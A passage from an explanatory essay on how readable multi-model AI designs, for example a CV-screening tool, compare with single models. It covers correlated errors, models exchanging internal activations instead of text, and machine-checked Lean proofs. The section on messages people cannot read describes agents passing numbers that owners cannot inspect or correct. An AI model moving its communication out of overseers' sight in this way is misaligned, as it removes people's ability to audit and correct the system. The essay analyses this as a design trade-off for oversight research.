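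In the earlier example of two models with error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, both were wrong 5.5% of the time. If the errors are misread entries on the form, and the models give the same wrong reading in 60% of those cases, the share of entries with an error that a comparison cannot reveal is

0.055 × 0.60 = 3.3%

If the errors were independent and the chance of agreement were one in three, the share would be 0.33%, a tenth as much. This result is only an illustration, because the correlation is assumed and the 60% comes from quiz questions. Comparing the models still reveals the entries on which they disagree, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of models. This problem may get worse as developers replace small models with better ones.

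### Messages that people cannot read

Text is a slow way for models to communicate because one model has to generate the message a token at a time and the other has to process every token again. Several research groups have therefore let models exchange internal numbers instead.

As a model processes text, its attention steps save numbers. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to translate one model's saved numbers into a form that another model could use. The pair answered questions roughly twice as fast as when the models exchanged text, and about 3–5% more accurately.

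*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou et al., 2025) goes further by having only the last agent write text. The agents are copies of one model, so they need no translator. Each agent feeds its last layer's output back in as its next input, without converting it to a word, and then passes its saved numbers to the next agent. On nine benchmarks, this approach was up to 14.6% more accurate than the alternatives, used 71–84% fewer output tokens, and ran about four times as fast.

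The experiments used small open-weight models, and the gains may not be as large in a frontier system. But they show that keeping messages readable is a design choice that can mean giving up some of those gains. In the hiring tool, the extracting model could send the scoring model thousands of numbers for each CV instead of a form. A log could store them all, but the owner could no longer look up the years of experience, correct an entry, or confirm that the names had not been passed on.

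A developer could still replace one of the separate parts of such a system or test the system's final output, but the messages between parts would no longer be readable, which was what made the design useful. Tools that describe activations in English might recover some of the content, with the same errors and gaps they have in a single network. The incentive is similar to the one for recurrent depth, where computing in activations also avoids generating text.

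### Results a computer can check

For some questions, readers don't need to know how the system found the answer. About 45% of the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 article by the Xena Project, which promotes this kind of mathematics.

Lean is a widely used program for such checks. A person or model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The kernel accepts a bad proof only if it has a bug, so a reader who trusts the kernel does not need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Whether the theorem is true does not depend on how the proof was found, even if the search involved lucky guesses, false starts, or computation that nobody can interpret.

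The proof also gives a complete argument for why the theorem follows from the axioms, though a proof written for a computer may be very hard for a person to learn from. It doesn't describe how the model came up with the idea.

A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because the computer cannot confirm this. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A careless formal statement can therefore be true while the intended one is false. But reading one statement and its definitions takes far less work than reading a long proof.

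How far other fields can use this route depends on whether someone can state exactly what counts as a correct result.

| Task | What a computer can check | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorem | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement says what they meant |
| Finding values that satisfy a set of exact rules | Whether the values satisfy every rule | Whether the rules describe the real problem |
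| Software with a full specification | A proof that the code meets it | Whether the specification covers what matters |
| Software with ordinary tests | The cases in the tests | All other cases |
| Ranking two bookkeepers | The totals, and compliance with exact rules | Whether the criteria and judgments are good |

Ordinary tests give much less assurance than proofs, because a program can pass all of them and fail on the next input. Most decisions about people resemble the last row.

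Checkable output also gives multi-model systems no particular advantage. A monolithic model can write a Lean proof, and Lean's kernel checks it the same way. If a developer mainly cares whether a theorem is true, a powerful single network with a reliable checker may be a better choice than a readable team of weaker models.

### Which of the claimed advantages have held up

Limiting what each part receives has the most direct support, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the same model on the same questions with and without the limit. They tested only one old model on four sets of questions, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown. Drexler's argument for such limits should still apply to larger models, although they may infer more of what they were not given.

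Complete logs help a reader narrow down where a failure occurred, but tests have not shown that a reader can reliably trace a mistake to its source. Re-running the system from a suspected step, which only a developer can do, slightly raised the share of steps correctly identified in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, from 30.3% to 33.3%. The claim that models from different companies provide independent checks has the least support, because the best models tend to make the same mistakes.

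Two other claimed advantages of multi-model systems are that developers can measure one part's error rate and can replace that part with another model. Engineers routinely do both, but it is largely untested whether either helps anyone understand how a whole system reaches its decisions. The experiments on failure attribution do not show whether it does, least of all for systems built from frontier models.

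Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would build the hiring tool twice around the same frontier model, once as a single call with a reasoning trace and once as separate parts with a form. They would give one group of people the trace and another the log, then ask both groups how each tool would rank the bookkeepers if A had no employment gap or B had no certificate. The group with more correct predictions would have had the more useful record. Researchers could also compare the tools' accuracy on applicants with known outcomes to see whether the tool with the more useful record was less accurate, and by how much.
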